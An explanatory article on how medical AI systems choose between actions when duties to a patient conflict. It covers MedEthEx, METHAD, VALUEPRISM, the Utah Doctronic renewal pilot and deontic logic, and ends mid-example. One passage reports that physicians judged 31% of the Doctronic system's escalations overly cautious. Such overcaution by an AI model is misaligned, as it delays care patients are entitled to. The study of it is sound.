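# How a medical AI system can choose between actions when its ethical duties conflict

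## Medical machines, permitted actions and conflicting duties

Machine ethics is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to make the behaviour of machines ethically acceptable, as distinct from how people use them. In medicine, much of the work concerns the fairly narrow problem of how a machine should choose between actions when its duties to a patient conflict. The machine usually has only a few actions open to it, and the one that best respects what the patient wants may also leave the patient worse off, so its builders have to give it a way to choose. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have written rules for this choice by hand, extracted them from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases and, more recently, left the choice to language models.

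In one of the field's earliest worked examples, a competent adult (someone able to make their own medical decisions) refuses a treatment that a health professional has recommended. The professional can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on this choice.

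In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs that forbid medication. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. The Andersons hold that the professional should accept the refusal, despite the likely result, because the decision is fully autonomous. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand his condition and the consequences of going without treatment. He must also be free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs, irrational fears and values that will probably change with time. If the same patient refused out of a passing panic about side effects, they think the professional should try again to change his mind, even though the infection would be just as dangerous and the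 drug just as effective.

### A short menu in practice

Permitted actions are the few actions that the machine may take or recommend in a given kind of situation. Here they are accepting and trying again. The designers set them before any particular patient arrives. The permitted actions do not include forcing treatment on the patient, so the machine cannot choose that even if its rule for choosing is very bad. A permitted action can still be wrong, as trying again is in the case of the religious patient.

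A system in Utah has almost as few permitted actions. Since January 2026, residents of the state have been able to ask an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The software first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and a prescription database. It then asks, as a doctor would, whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness, and overdue laboratory tests. After that it can do one of three things: send the renewal to the patient's pharmacy, escalate the case to a licensed physician, or, if it cannot match the patient to the prescription, tell the user that it is unable to help.

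The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, which includes no controlled substances. Butalbital and flecainide have since come off the list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients can ask for a human physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it back to a physician.

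This seemingly clerical task involves a conflict of duties much like the one in the refusal case. For example, a patient on a blood-pressure drug may mention mild dizziness. Renewing the prescription at once keeps the patient supplied with a beneficial medicine. Escalating the case guards against a harm that the software may have missed, but the patient may run out of pills during the delay. The agreement handles this with thresholds, requiring the system to escalate when a case is more complex than a set limit, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.

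Setting those thresholds is as much an ethical decision as a technical one, as the early results show fairly clearly. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, responded that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. State officials listed the same overcaution as a good thing in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ in how much weight they give to prompt treatment and to avoiding harm. The figures are weak evidence of safety because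 the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

In the spring of 2026, members of the medical board, who had learned of the pilot from the news, called for a halt. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That remained true in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. About three months after the launch, the state's status page, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The first term ran to October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision by the office. *Utah approves slew of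 health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah has also approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review.

### Duties without a ranking

The idea that duties can conflict without either being a mistake goes back, in its modern form, to the British philosopher W. D. Ross and his book *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross rejected theories that derive every obligation from one supreme principle. He proposed several prima facie duties instead. A prima facie duty binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. His list has seven:

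- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing the most good
- non-maleficence, or doing the least harm
- self-improvement

Ross did not regard his list of duties as complete. He thought the duty not to harm was generally more binding than the duty to do good, which is how he explains the intuition that one may not kill one person to save five. Beyond a few remarks of this kind, he thought there were no general rules for comparing the duties, and that a person has to look at the particular case and judge.

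Tom Beauchamp and James Childress brought this way of thinking into medicine with *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Their approach, which philosophers call principlism, has four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's own decision), beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Ross's list includes all of these except autonomy, which Anderson and colleagues connect with medicine's move away from paternalism and towards giving patients a more active part in their care. In the refusal dilemma, autonomy favours accepting the patient's refusal, while beneficence and non-maleficence usually favour trying again to persuade the patient. Justice is not relevant to this dilemma, but it would be if, for example, the treatment were scarce and other patients were waiting.

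When principles conflict, Beauchamp and Childress ask the clinician to specify and to balance. Specifying a principle means adding to whom it applies, when, and under what conditions, until it is definite enough to apply to the situation. For example, "respect autonomy" is too vague to settle whether to accept a patient's refusal, but many cases can be settled by narrowing it to "accept a refusal from a competent adult who understands the consequences and is under no pressure". Specification sometimes removes the conflict. If it doesn't, the clinician has to balance the principles by judging which has more weight in this case and giving reasons. Beauchamp and Childress put conditions on that judgement. There must be better reasons for following the chosen principle than the infringed one, a realistic prospect of achieving what the infringement is for, and no morally preferable alternative.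 The clinician must also keep the infringement as small as possible, limit its bad effects, and treat everyone involved impartially.

These conditions rule out much bad reasoning, but they do not determine which action is right. Two conscientious clinicians could satisfy all of them and still disagree about whether one more conversation with a frightened patient would be kind or would pressure the patient.

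Neither account puts the principles in a fixed order, though that would be simpler, because either order gives the wrong answer in one of the two cases of the refusal dilemma. Accepting a refusal always respects the patient's wishes more than contesting it, so if autonomy came first, the professional would never try again, even with the panicking patient who will die of a curable infection. If non-maleficence came first, the professional would go back to argue with the religious patient, whose decision is as considered as such decisions get. The right choice depends on how much of each duty is at stake, which varies from patient to patient.

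### What a decision procedure adds

A decision procedure is a step-by-step method that takes a described situation and either returns one permitted action or refers the choice to a person. It does not have to rank the duties, and can let autonomy prevail in some kinds of cases and give way in others, as long as it specifies which. A designer can use a list of duties to identify what to consider, but needs a procedure to get from those considerations to an action.

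Anderson and colleagues thought this addition essential to the theory itself, not just convenient for programmers. They hold any theory of right action to four tests: it should be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be practical to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that Ross's original theory can fail all four. It is inconsistent because an action in a single dilemma may be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. It is also incomplete and impractical because it identifies no single correct action. Because Ross leaves conflicts to intuition, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it is the most important, and some of these actions will seem plainly wrong to experts and most other people.

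The charge of inconsistency seems the weakest of these. Ross could reply that a prima facie duty is only a consideration in favour of an act, and that considerations on opposite sides do not contradict each other. They would do so only if both were final verdicts, and Ross allows only one final verdict.

The incompleteness of Ross's list of duties is harder to dismiss, at least for anyone who has to build a machine. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson point out that appealing to intuition doesn't help a machine. They doubt that it helps people much more, since people may have no intuition about a case or may have different ones. In their example, someone has promised to clean out their elderly parents' gutters today, then gets a call from a stranded friend to whom they owe a favour. Fidelity, gratitude and beneficence all apply, but Ross's list provides no way to decide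 between them.

Rationalisation is also a danger, and a procedure only partly removes it. The procedure stops people who want a particular answer from promoting a favourite duty at the last moment, but they can still slant the description of the case, for example by calling a refusal "not fully autonomous" because it is inconvenient. That description stays on record, so others can challenge it.

### Advising and acting

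A decision procedure can be used in a machine that recommends a permitted action to a person, who then decides, or in one that carries out the action itself. MedEthEx is an adviser. The Andersons also built EthEl, a machine that acts. It reminds patients to take their medication and determines when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor. Notifying the supervisor corresponds to "try again" in the original dilemma.

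The team had practical reasons for starting with advice. An adviser can serve a small group of users in a limited set of circumstances, and the public will probably accept it more easily. It can ask its user for the facts it needs. Ethicists do not agree about every dilemma, and an adviser can pass the contested ones to the human user. Anderson and Anderson write that machines should probably not act at all where no consensus exists. Stroud and Sharp (2026), in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, also foresee an advisory role in hospital ethics consultations, where an AI system might offer an ethicist a second opinion on a complex case.

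A system that only advises can easily hand a decision to a person, because one is already there. For a system that acts, handing over is another possible action, with its own ethical drawbacks. For example, when EthEl contacts a supervisor, it goes against the wishes of a patient who has just said no.

The same software can also move from one role to the other. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a physician must authorise each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the system is in effect an adviser. In the second phase, it sends renewals directly and, under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The move from the first phase to the second now happens one group of medicines at a time, after 250 filled prescriptions in the group and with the state's approval. The menu of actions and the method of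 choosing can stay the same after that move, but a wrong choice then reaches the patient before a physician has seen it.

### Compliance

A machine with several duties will often leave one unsatisfied, so counting unsatisfied duties is a poor way to judge its conduct. Here, a machine complies if it takes the action that its duties together require in the case at hand. It does not wrongly breach a duty if it sets that duty aside because a stronger one overrides it. A machine that recommends accepting the religious patient's refusal complies, even though a preventable death will probably follow. If it instead recommended trying again to persuade the patient, it would serve both beneficence and non-maleficence but fail to comply.

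An overridden duty still matters, however. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should still feel some compunction and owes the other party something to make up for it. Similarly, a medical professional who accepts a patient's refusal can still treat the patient's pain and make clear that the antibiotic remains available.

Under this definition, a reviewer cannot tell from the action alone whether the machine overrode a duty or ignored it. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and to report how often physicians agree with the system. That rate can show that a physician would have renewed a prescription where the software escalated. To find out whether the software had considered the harm the delay could cause, a reviewer would have to check the log, which would have to include the reasons for the decision.

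## Scoring each action against each duty

A language model can read a case as ordinary text, but the other decision procedures in this field need the case in a form that lets them compare actions. Usually, the designers list the permitted actions, and then someone gives each action a duty score for each duty. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

### Listing the actions

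The list should include waiting and handing the case to a person, which are easy to overlook because they look like doing nothing. Both have duty scores like any other action. If a machine waits an hour before reminding a patient about a missed dose, for example, the patient goes an hour without the drug. The Andersons later programmed an eldercare robot that could recharge itself, look for tasks, engage with the patient, remind the patient about medication, warn a patient who refused it, or notify an overseer. In one example, a reminder scored 0 for respect for autonomy, a warning scored −1, and notifying the overseer scored −2.

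The system cannot choose an action that is missing from its list, however good that action is, and the omission cannot be detected from the scores of the other actions. Suppose a patient in severe pain refuses an operation. If the list contains only "accept the refusal" and "try again", autonomy and beneficence conflict. Treating the pain and asking again in the evening might satisfy both duties, in which case they conflicted only because the list was too short. Beauchamp and Childress require that there be no morally preferable alternative, but a procedure can check this condition only against the actions on its list.

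Researchers who want to measure how people weigh duties sometimes deliberately limit the available actions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and language models 50 clinical dilemmas, a set they call VALUEPRISM, each with exactly two possible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and her parents want all treatment to continue. Respondents must choose whether to continue intensive care or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable. The description rules out a time-limited trial of treatment and a transfer, though clinicians on a real ward would probably suggest these early on. Allowing only two options makes the answers comparable, but Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out information gathering, consultation, negotiation and other actions that might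 resolve the dilemma differently.

Longer lists of actions and duties take more work to score. Two actions and three duties need six scores, while the eldercare robot's six actions and seven duties need 42. A designer can reasonably drop an action that no clinician would consider. Waiting and handing over should stay on the list even if the procedure rarely selects them, because they are the sensible options when nobody is sure of the scores.

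### The MedEthEx scale

Anderson and colleagues score each action from −2, a serious violation of a duty, to +2, the greatest satisfaction of it. For the refusal dilemma they give each number a specific meaning:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Will likely prevent severe harm | Will likely improve quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision fully autonomous |
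| +1 | Will likely prevent some harm | Will likely improve quality of life somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision not fully autonomous |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | Will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved quality of life somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
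| −2 | Will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved quality of life significantly | Not used |

Autonomy never scores 0 or −2 because the dilemma always involves the patient's wishes but never involves forcing treatment. For each duty, the program takes users through a branching series of questions based on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma and uses the answers to reach a score, so users do not have to pick the numbers themselves.

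Some features of this scale are debatable. It treats failing to prevent a harm as causing it, so a professional who accepts a patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic scores −2 for non-maleficence. Many doctors would say the infection caused the harm. The scale can also count one misfortune under two duties. When a patient refuses chemotherapy, Anderson and colleagues count dying sooner as a harm and losing a somewhat longer life as a missed benefit. These are more or less the same thing, so a rule that added the scores would count it twice.

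The beneficence scores compare each action with "the other action", which makes sense only when there are two actions. A designer who adds waiting as a third action needs a fixed baseline instead, such as how the patient would fare without any treatment.

Each score also combines several quantities. Anderson and colleagues merge how strongly an action affects a duty, for how long, and for how many people, and the word "likely" adds probability. The scale therefore has no obvious place for a small chance of death, which is severe but unlikely. Jeremy, an earlier program by the same team, followed the utilitarian principle of producing the greatest net pleasure, and it kept amount and probability separate. Its user rated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy then multiplied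 the two numbers for each person and added up the results.

### Four refusals and their score differences

Anderson and colleagues scored four cases in detail. Of the four patients, only the religious one made a fully autonomous decision.

One of these three patients has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The professional should accept his refusal, because arguing could do so little good. Another patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he does not have cancer. The third patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a very large benign growth from his face. The growth has harmed his career and social life, and after repeated rejection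 he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that he is refusing because he is depressed, and that surgery could vastly improve his life. The professional should try again to persuade both the cancer patient and the patient with the growth.

In the table, each set of three numbers gives non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Refused treatment and reason | Accept | Try again | Accept minus try again | Right action |
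|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 | Accept |
| Minor remedy, false rumour | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Try again |
| Facial surgery, depression | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −4, +2 | Try again |

For each duty, the score difference is one action's score minus the other's. For the religious patient, accepting scores −2 for non-maleficence and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −2 − 2 = −4. In this table, a negative difference means that trying again scores higher on that duty, and a positive one means that accepting does. Subtracting in the other order reverses every sign. Anderson and colleagues always subtract the wrong action's scores from the right action's, so they list the chemotherapy case as +2, +2, −2 and the facial surgery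 case as 0, +4, −2.

The right action depends on the size of the differences as well as their signs. In all four cases autonomy favours accepting and beneficence favours trying again, yet the right action varies. The minor remedy and the chemotherapy differ only in non-maleficence, where the difference goes from 0 to −2. The minor remedy and the facial surgery differ only in beneficence, where the difference goes from −2 to −4. Either change is enough to make trying again the right action.

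The refusal dilemma has only 18 possible sets of differences, because there are three levels of preventable harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy. If each difference could be any whole number from −4 to +4, there would be 729. The patient who refuses the antibiotic out of panic would have differences of −4, −4 and +2. These are only one point away from the religious patient's differences, so one judgement about a patient's state of mind can determine whether the system recommends letting him die of a curable infection.

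### METHAD's twenty questions

Users of METHAD, an advisory program for many kinds of clinical dilemma, answer twenty questions instead of scoring duties directly. The program uses their answers to calculate how strongly to recommend a treatment. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, based the questions on the variables that usually matter in clinical ethics committees' discussions. METHAD's list of actions is as short as MedEthEx's, since it advises only on whether to carry out a treatment. Meier and colleagues note that this excludes the many other matters on which people consult clinical ethicists.

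The first questions cover the patient's present health and how it would probably develop without the treatment. The program needs this baseline because the value of an extra month of life can vary greatly between patients. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment is expected to add to life expectancy and quality of life, and how probable those gains are. A slider records which of the two matters more to the patient, because some treatments, such as dialysis, prolong life but lower its quality. For non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses in life expectancy and quality of life, their probabilities, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

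For autonomy, the user states whether the patient is of age and rates the patient's decisional capacity as absent, marginal, moderate or full. Clinicians usually judge capacity as simply present or absent, and Meier and colleagues offer the middle levels as an experiment. If capacity is impaired, METHAD considers any advance directive, a document recording the patient's wishes beforehand, and how well it fits the present decision. It can also consider a surrogate decision-maker's view and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, METHAD should go only by the expected benefits and harms.

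Unlike the MedEthEx scale, these questions separate the size of an effect from its probability. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) contrasts the numerical inputs with the verbal descriptions that chatbots take. The numbers still involve a good deal of judgement. People who have never had a particular disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have it, which is one reason Meier and colleagues want patients to help answer the questions. They also let users choose the quality-of-life questionnaire that suits the illness.

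Some of the four refusals fit METHAD's questions better than others. The facial surgery is easy to describe as a large and likely gain in quality of life at little risk. The refusal based on a false rumour is harder to describe. MedEthEx treats such a decision as less than fully autonomous, but METHAD's user would apparently have to express that by lowering the patient's capacity rating, even though the patient is a competent adult.

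Leaving out a question can distort the program's advice as badly as leaving out an action. Meier and colleagues warn that without a question about losses in quality of life, the program would learn to recommend any treatment with a large enough gain in life expectancy, provided the patient consented. Some patients would then live an extra year in excruciating pain. Adding questions reduces this danger, but a program with too many saves its users no time.

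### VALUEPRISM's tags

Chandak and colleagues use coarser scores than MedEthEx. A tag records whether a recommendation promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral towards (0) each of the four principles, so the difference between two recommendations on a principle can run from −2 to +2. In one case, the option to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and non-maleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

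A program checks the tags of every case against four structural constraints:

- The two recommendations must not both promote, or both violate, the same principle.
- The case must involve at least two principles.
- The recommendations must conflict, by promoting different principles, violating different principles, or taking opposite sides on the same one.
- Neither recommendation may dominate, so one that only violates principles cannot be paired with one that promotes any.

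A case may offer two recommendations that each violate principles and uphold none, as a choice between evils. The team added each constraint after finding a specific fault in the cases a language model drafted.

The ban on dominance is also useful for building a decision procedure. If one action does at least as well as the other on every duty, and better on at least one, the machine can choose it without weighing the duties against each other. The first constraint suits a graded scale less well. Two treatments may both harm the patient, one much more than the other, and the tags cannot record this difference, but a scale from −2 to +2 can.

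The tags leave out information needed to decide the refusal cases. If only the sign of each MedEthEx score is kept, the religious patient and the cancer patient have identical tags. In both cases, accepting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence and non-maleficence, and trying again does the reverse. The minor remedy and facial surgery cases also have the same tags as each other. Yet the right action differs within each pair, so no rule that used only the tags could get all four cases right. VALUEPRISM avoids this problem because physicians and models read the full case before choosing, and the tags are used only afterwards, to infer their priorities.

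### How far physicians agree on the scores

A procedure that depends on scores will give inconsistent results if the people who supply them score inconsistently. To check for this, Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians tag the 50 cases again, without seeing the original tags or one another's. Two physicians tagged each of 43 cases, and three tagged each of the other seven. For each case, a physician gave eight tags, one for each combination of recommendation and principle.

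Pairs of physicians chose the same tag 59% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The physicians agreed with the original tags 70% of the time.

In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other chose "promotes" or "violates", so they disagreed about whether the principle was involved at all. In the other 17%, or only about 7% of all comparisons, one chose "promotes" and the other chose "violates".

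This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most common kind of disagreement can reverse a recommendation. The case where the patient refuses the minor remedy and the one where the patient refuses chemotherapy differ only in whether non-maleficence is involved, and that difference decides whether the professional should try again.

Agreement among other physicians might well be lower, since all eight had helped to build or approve the set of cases. But the cases are difficult by design, and concrete questions like those in MedEthEx and METHAD may produce more consistent answers than abstract tags. Neither team's article reports testing whether two users would describe the same patient in the same way. A builder could test this with little effort by having two clinicians score a sample of cases independently and counting how often their scores lead to different actions.

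### Why justice is often left out

MedEthEx and METHAD both omit the duty of justice. Anderson and colleagues did not need it for MedEthEx's refusal dilemma and left it for later work, in which they hoped to learn how much bioethicists agree about it. METHAD covers many more kinds of cases, so the omission is harder to defend there.

Meier and colleagues argue that the principle of justice requires healthcare to be distributed fairly but does not settle what is fair. Libertarians emphasise individual freedom, communitarians the welfare of the community, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. The British National Health Service relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of life, while the United States has traditionally left more to individuals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries issued very different guidelines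 for allocating intensive-care beds. Even people who share a theory of justice can calculate fairness in many ways. The researchers did not want to build assumptions about health policy into a pilot study, so they limited METHAD to the individual patient and left questions such as cost to its user.

These are good reasons not to fix one theory of justice for every hospital, but each hospital could still enter its own allocation policy, much as METHAD lets patients enter their own attitude to risk. VALUEPRISM shows that justice can at least be tagged, and justice conflicts with autonomy in 17 of the 50 cases. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* gives a different reason for setting justice aside. Justice determines which procedures are available to which groups of patients, and doctors can consider separately what they owe an individual patient. That separation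 works when someone has already made the allocation decision.

The omission matters more in some decisions than in others. In *Presentation of ethical criteria during medical decision-making for critically ill patients*, 24 respondents rated criteria for choosing a therapy from 0 to 5. They gave fair distribution of resources an average of 3.83 and autonomy 4.83. But in *Challenges for Medical Students in Applying Ethical Principles*, 48% of medical students allocating scarce life-saving devices based their final decision on justice, more than on any other principle.

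Without justice scores, a procedure has no basis for deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. It also doesn't account for the time that handing a case to a clinician takes away from other patients, so a machine that uses it will tend to hand over cases too often.

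## What a rule for choosing must satisfy

A rule for choosing can be faulty in ways that have little to do with medicine. It might give no answer for certain patients, or it might rank accepting a refusal above trying again and also rank trying again above accepting the refusal. A designer can check for these faults before asking whether the rule's choices are ethically right, but first has to state exactly what the rule is and what it must do.

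Let M be the menu, the set of permitted actions in a case, and let s(a, d) be the score of action a for duty d. A rule for choosing is a function f that takes the menu and the scores and returns either one action from M or the output h, which means "hand over to a person". Handing over can also be a scored action on the menu, but the rule returns h when no action wins.

Many rules compare two actions at a time. Anderson and colleagues write supersedes(a, b), which can be shortened to a ≻ b, when a is ethically preferable to b according to the rule. Their procedure returns an action that supersedes every other available action. If there is no such action, the user has to decide.

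### Seven requirements

The rule must always return an answer, which means f(M, s) must have a value for every non-empty menu and every set of scores. Suppose a rule is to try again if the beneficence difference is above 2 and to accept if it is below 2. This rule gives no answer for a patient whose difference is exactly 2, and a robot using it might do nothing when a dose is due.

The rule must also return only permitted actions: f(M, s) ∈ M ∪ {h}. A language model choosing between accepting a patient's refusal of a drug and trying again would break this requirement if it recommended hiding the drug in the patient's food.

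No action may be preferable to itself, so a ≻ a is never true. A programmer can break this requirement by writing "at least as good" instead of "better". If a ≻ b whenever a scores at least as high as b for autonomy, then calling the nurse is preferable to itself. Worse, if calling the day nurse and calling the ward nurse have the same autonomy score, each is preferable to the other.

That breaks asymmetry, which requires that if a ≻ b, then not b ≻ a. A rule that ranks one action above another whenever it does better on at least one duty also breaks asymmetry. For the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic, accepting the refusal does better on autonomy and trying again does better on non-maleficence. Each action therefore supersedes the other, and the program's advice may depend on which comparison it makes first. The rule that MedEthEx learned from ethicists' verdicts permits both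 faults.

Preferences must not form a cycle a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ … ≻ aₙ ≻ a₁. Suppose a robot's rule ranks reminding a patient above waiting, waiting above calling a nurse, and calling a nurse above reminding. Whichever of these the robot does, the rule ranks another action above it. A designer can rule out cycles by making the relation transitive as well as asymmetric, so that a ≻ b and b ≻ c together imply a ≻ c. Anderson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the relations between duties are transitive, so they chose a learning method that does not assume they are.

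The rule must never choose an action if another is at least as good on every duty and better on at least one. Formally, if s(a, d) ≥ s(b, d) for every duty d, and s(a, d) > s(b, d) for at least one, then f(M, s) ≠ b. Suppose two painkillers work equally well and the patient is equally willing to take either, but one upsets the stomach. A rule that counts only serious violations treats them as tied, and may choose the harsher drug if it breaks ties alphabetically. However, this requirement considers only the listed duties, so if justice isn't among them, it rules out the harsher drug even when the gentler one is scarce.

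Finally, adding an irrelevant action must not change the choice. If f(M ∪ {c}, s) = a for some action a in M, then f(M, s) = a. When a new action c is added, the program may choose c, or hand the case over because c makes it too hard, but it may not switch from one old action to another. A program would break this requirement if it recommended accepting a refusal, then switched to trying again because the options now included a hospital transfer it would never choose.

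If a rule compares two actions only by their own scores, this last mistake can't occur in the comparison, but it can still occur in the scoring. MedEthEx scores beneficence against "the other action", so a third action that would greatly improve the patient's life, but be unacceptable in other ways, could lower the score for accepting from −1 to −2. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) argues for relaxing menu independence, the assumption that one fixed preference order governs the choice from every menu. A new option can be informative. For example, waiting is safer if a cardiologist is on call. But a designer can include that information in the score for waiting, where a reviewer will see it.

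### The contradiction in deontic logic

Builders who write duties directly into a logic have a problem even before they compare actions. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "it ought to be that A" means that A is true in every acceptable world. An acceptable world is a way things could go in which everyone meets all their obligations. The logic assumes that at least one such world exists.

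Now take three statements about the religious patient. The professional ought to accept his refusal (A). The professional ought to try again (B). It is impossible to do both. In symbols, with O for "ought" and ◇ for "it is possible that", these are OA, OB and ¬◇(A ∧ B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the two further principles that turn them into a contradiction:

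1. Obligations add up, so OA and OB give O(A ∧ B). The professional ought to do both.
2. Ought implies can, so O(A ∧ B) gives ◇(A ∧ B). It is possible to do both, which the third statement denies.

The picture of worlds leads to the same result. An acceptable world would have to contain both acts, but no world can, so no world is acceptable.

A conflict between two duties can also make every other action obligatory, even if a designer deletes the axiom that forbids conflicts. If the program still has a duty to bring about A and a duty to bring about not-A, it can combine them into a duty to bring about a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, and in standard deontic logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. The program could therefore derive a duty to amputate a patient's leg from two conflicting duties about an antibiotic.

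Logicians can prevent this by giving up one of the principles involved, but then they also lose useful inferences. Suppose the same professional ought to give pain relief and ought, if giving it, to check for allergies. It should follow that the professional ought to check for allergies, but without the principle it no longer does, even though the pain relief has nothing to do with the conflict. Some newer logics suspend the principles only for the obligations that conflict.

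Builders can instead make the duties conditional, so that each applies only when its condition holds. For example, "if the refusal is fully autonomous, accept it" and "if the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the patient may die, try again" never apply together. Beauchamp and Childress call this specification. It removes only the conflicts that the builders foresaw.

The rule also needs more than an ordinary "if" to express conditional duties. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle, adapted here to nursing. A nurse ought to visit a patient at home. It ought to be that, if she goes, she tells him she is coming. If she does not go, she ought not to tell him so. She does not go. These four statements are consistent, but a direct translation into standard deontic logic implies both that she ought to tell him and that she ought not to. The puzzle matters for a reminder robot, which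 has to choose what to do after it has missed a reminder.

A defeasible duty holds by default but has exceptions. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, use Plato's example that one ought to return what one has borrowed, but not a weapon to a lender who has since gone mad. In their system, each rule specifies what the known facts must imply, and must not imply, for it to apply. For example, a rule to accept a patient's refusal could apply unless the facts imply that the patient is delirious. Learning a new fact can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, consider this kind of logic suitable for ethics because ethical rules allow exceptions.

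Prioritised duties are defeasible duties with an order of precedence. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) applies the philosopher John Horty's version to a simulated delivery robot on a narrow bridge. A person in the water gives the robot a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge gives it a reason not to push anyone off. The robot follows both reasons if possible, and otherwise uses the order of precedence to choose between them.

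For refusals, the order might be "accept a fully autonomous refusal", then "try to prevent a death", then "accept a refusal". This order gives the right answer for both the religious patient and the panicking one, which no fixed order of autonomy and non-maleficence can do. It works because the rules are narrower than the duties behind them, so one rule based on autonomy can come first and another last.

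The robot laws in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) also rank individual rules. Their logic includes an operator that lists what is due if an obligation is not met. This resembles Ross's idea that someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes something for it.

None of these logics supplies the order of precedence. If two defaults conflict and neither comes first, Piazza and Sabatini's approach yields more than one consistent set of conclusions, and someone still has to choose between them. The professional ought to accept in one set and try again in another.

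### Duties as voters

One simple way to choose without ranking the duties is to count each duty as a vote. The system ranks the actions by their scores on each duty, and one action beats another if it ranks higher on more duties.

Majority voting gets only one of the four refusal cases right, because it ignores how much of each duty is at stake. For the antibiotic, non-maleficence and beneficence outvote autonomy, so the rule wrongly recommends trying again. It recommends the same for the chemotherapy, which is right. The votes tie for the minor remedy and the facial surgery, because non-maleficence favours neither action.

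With three possible actions, there may be no best one. Suppose a patient with a failing memory refuses her evening blood thinner and can't say whether she has already taken it. A robot can accept the refusal, remind her again or notify a nurse. Reminding her is most likely to get her the drug's benefit tonight, but it risks a double dose, which for her would be more dangerous than a missed one. The nurse can count the tablets, but only later in the evening, and the patient does not want a nurse.

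| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Remind | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Notify | +2 | +1 | −2 |

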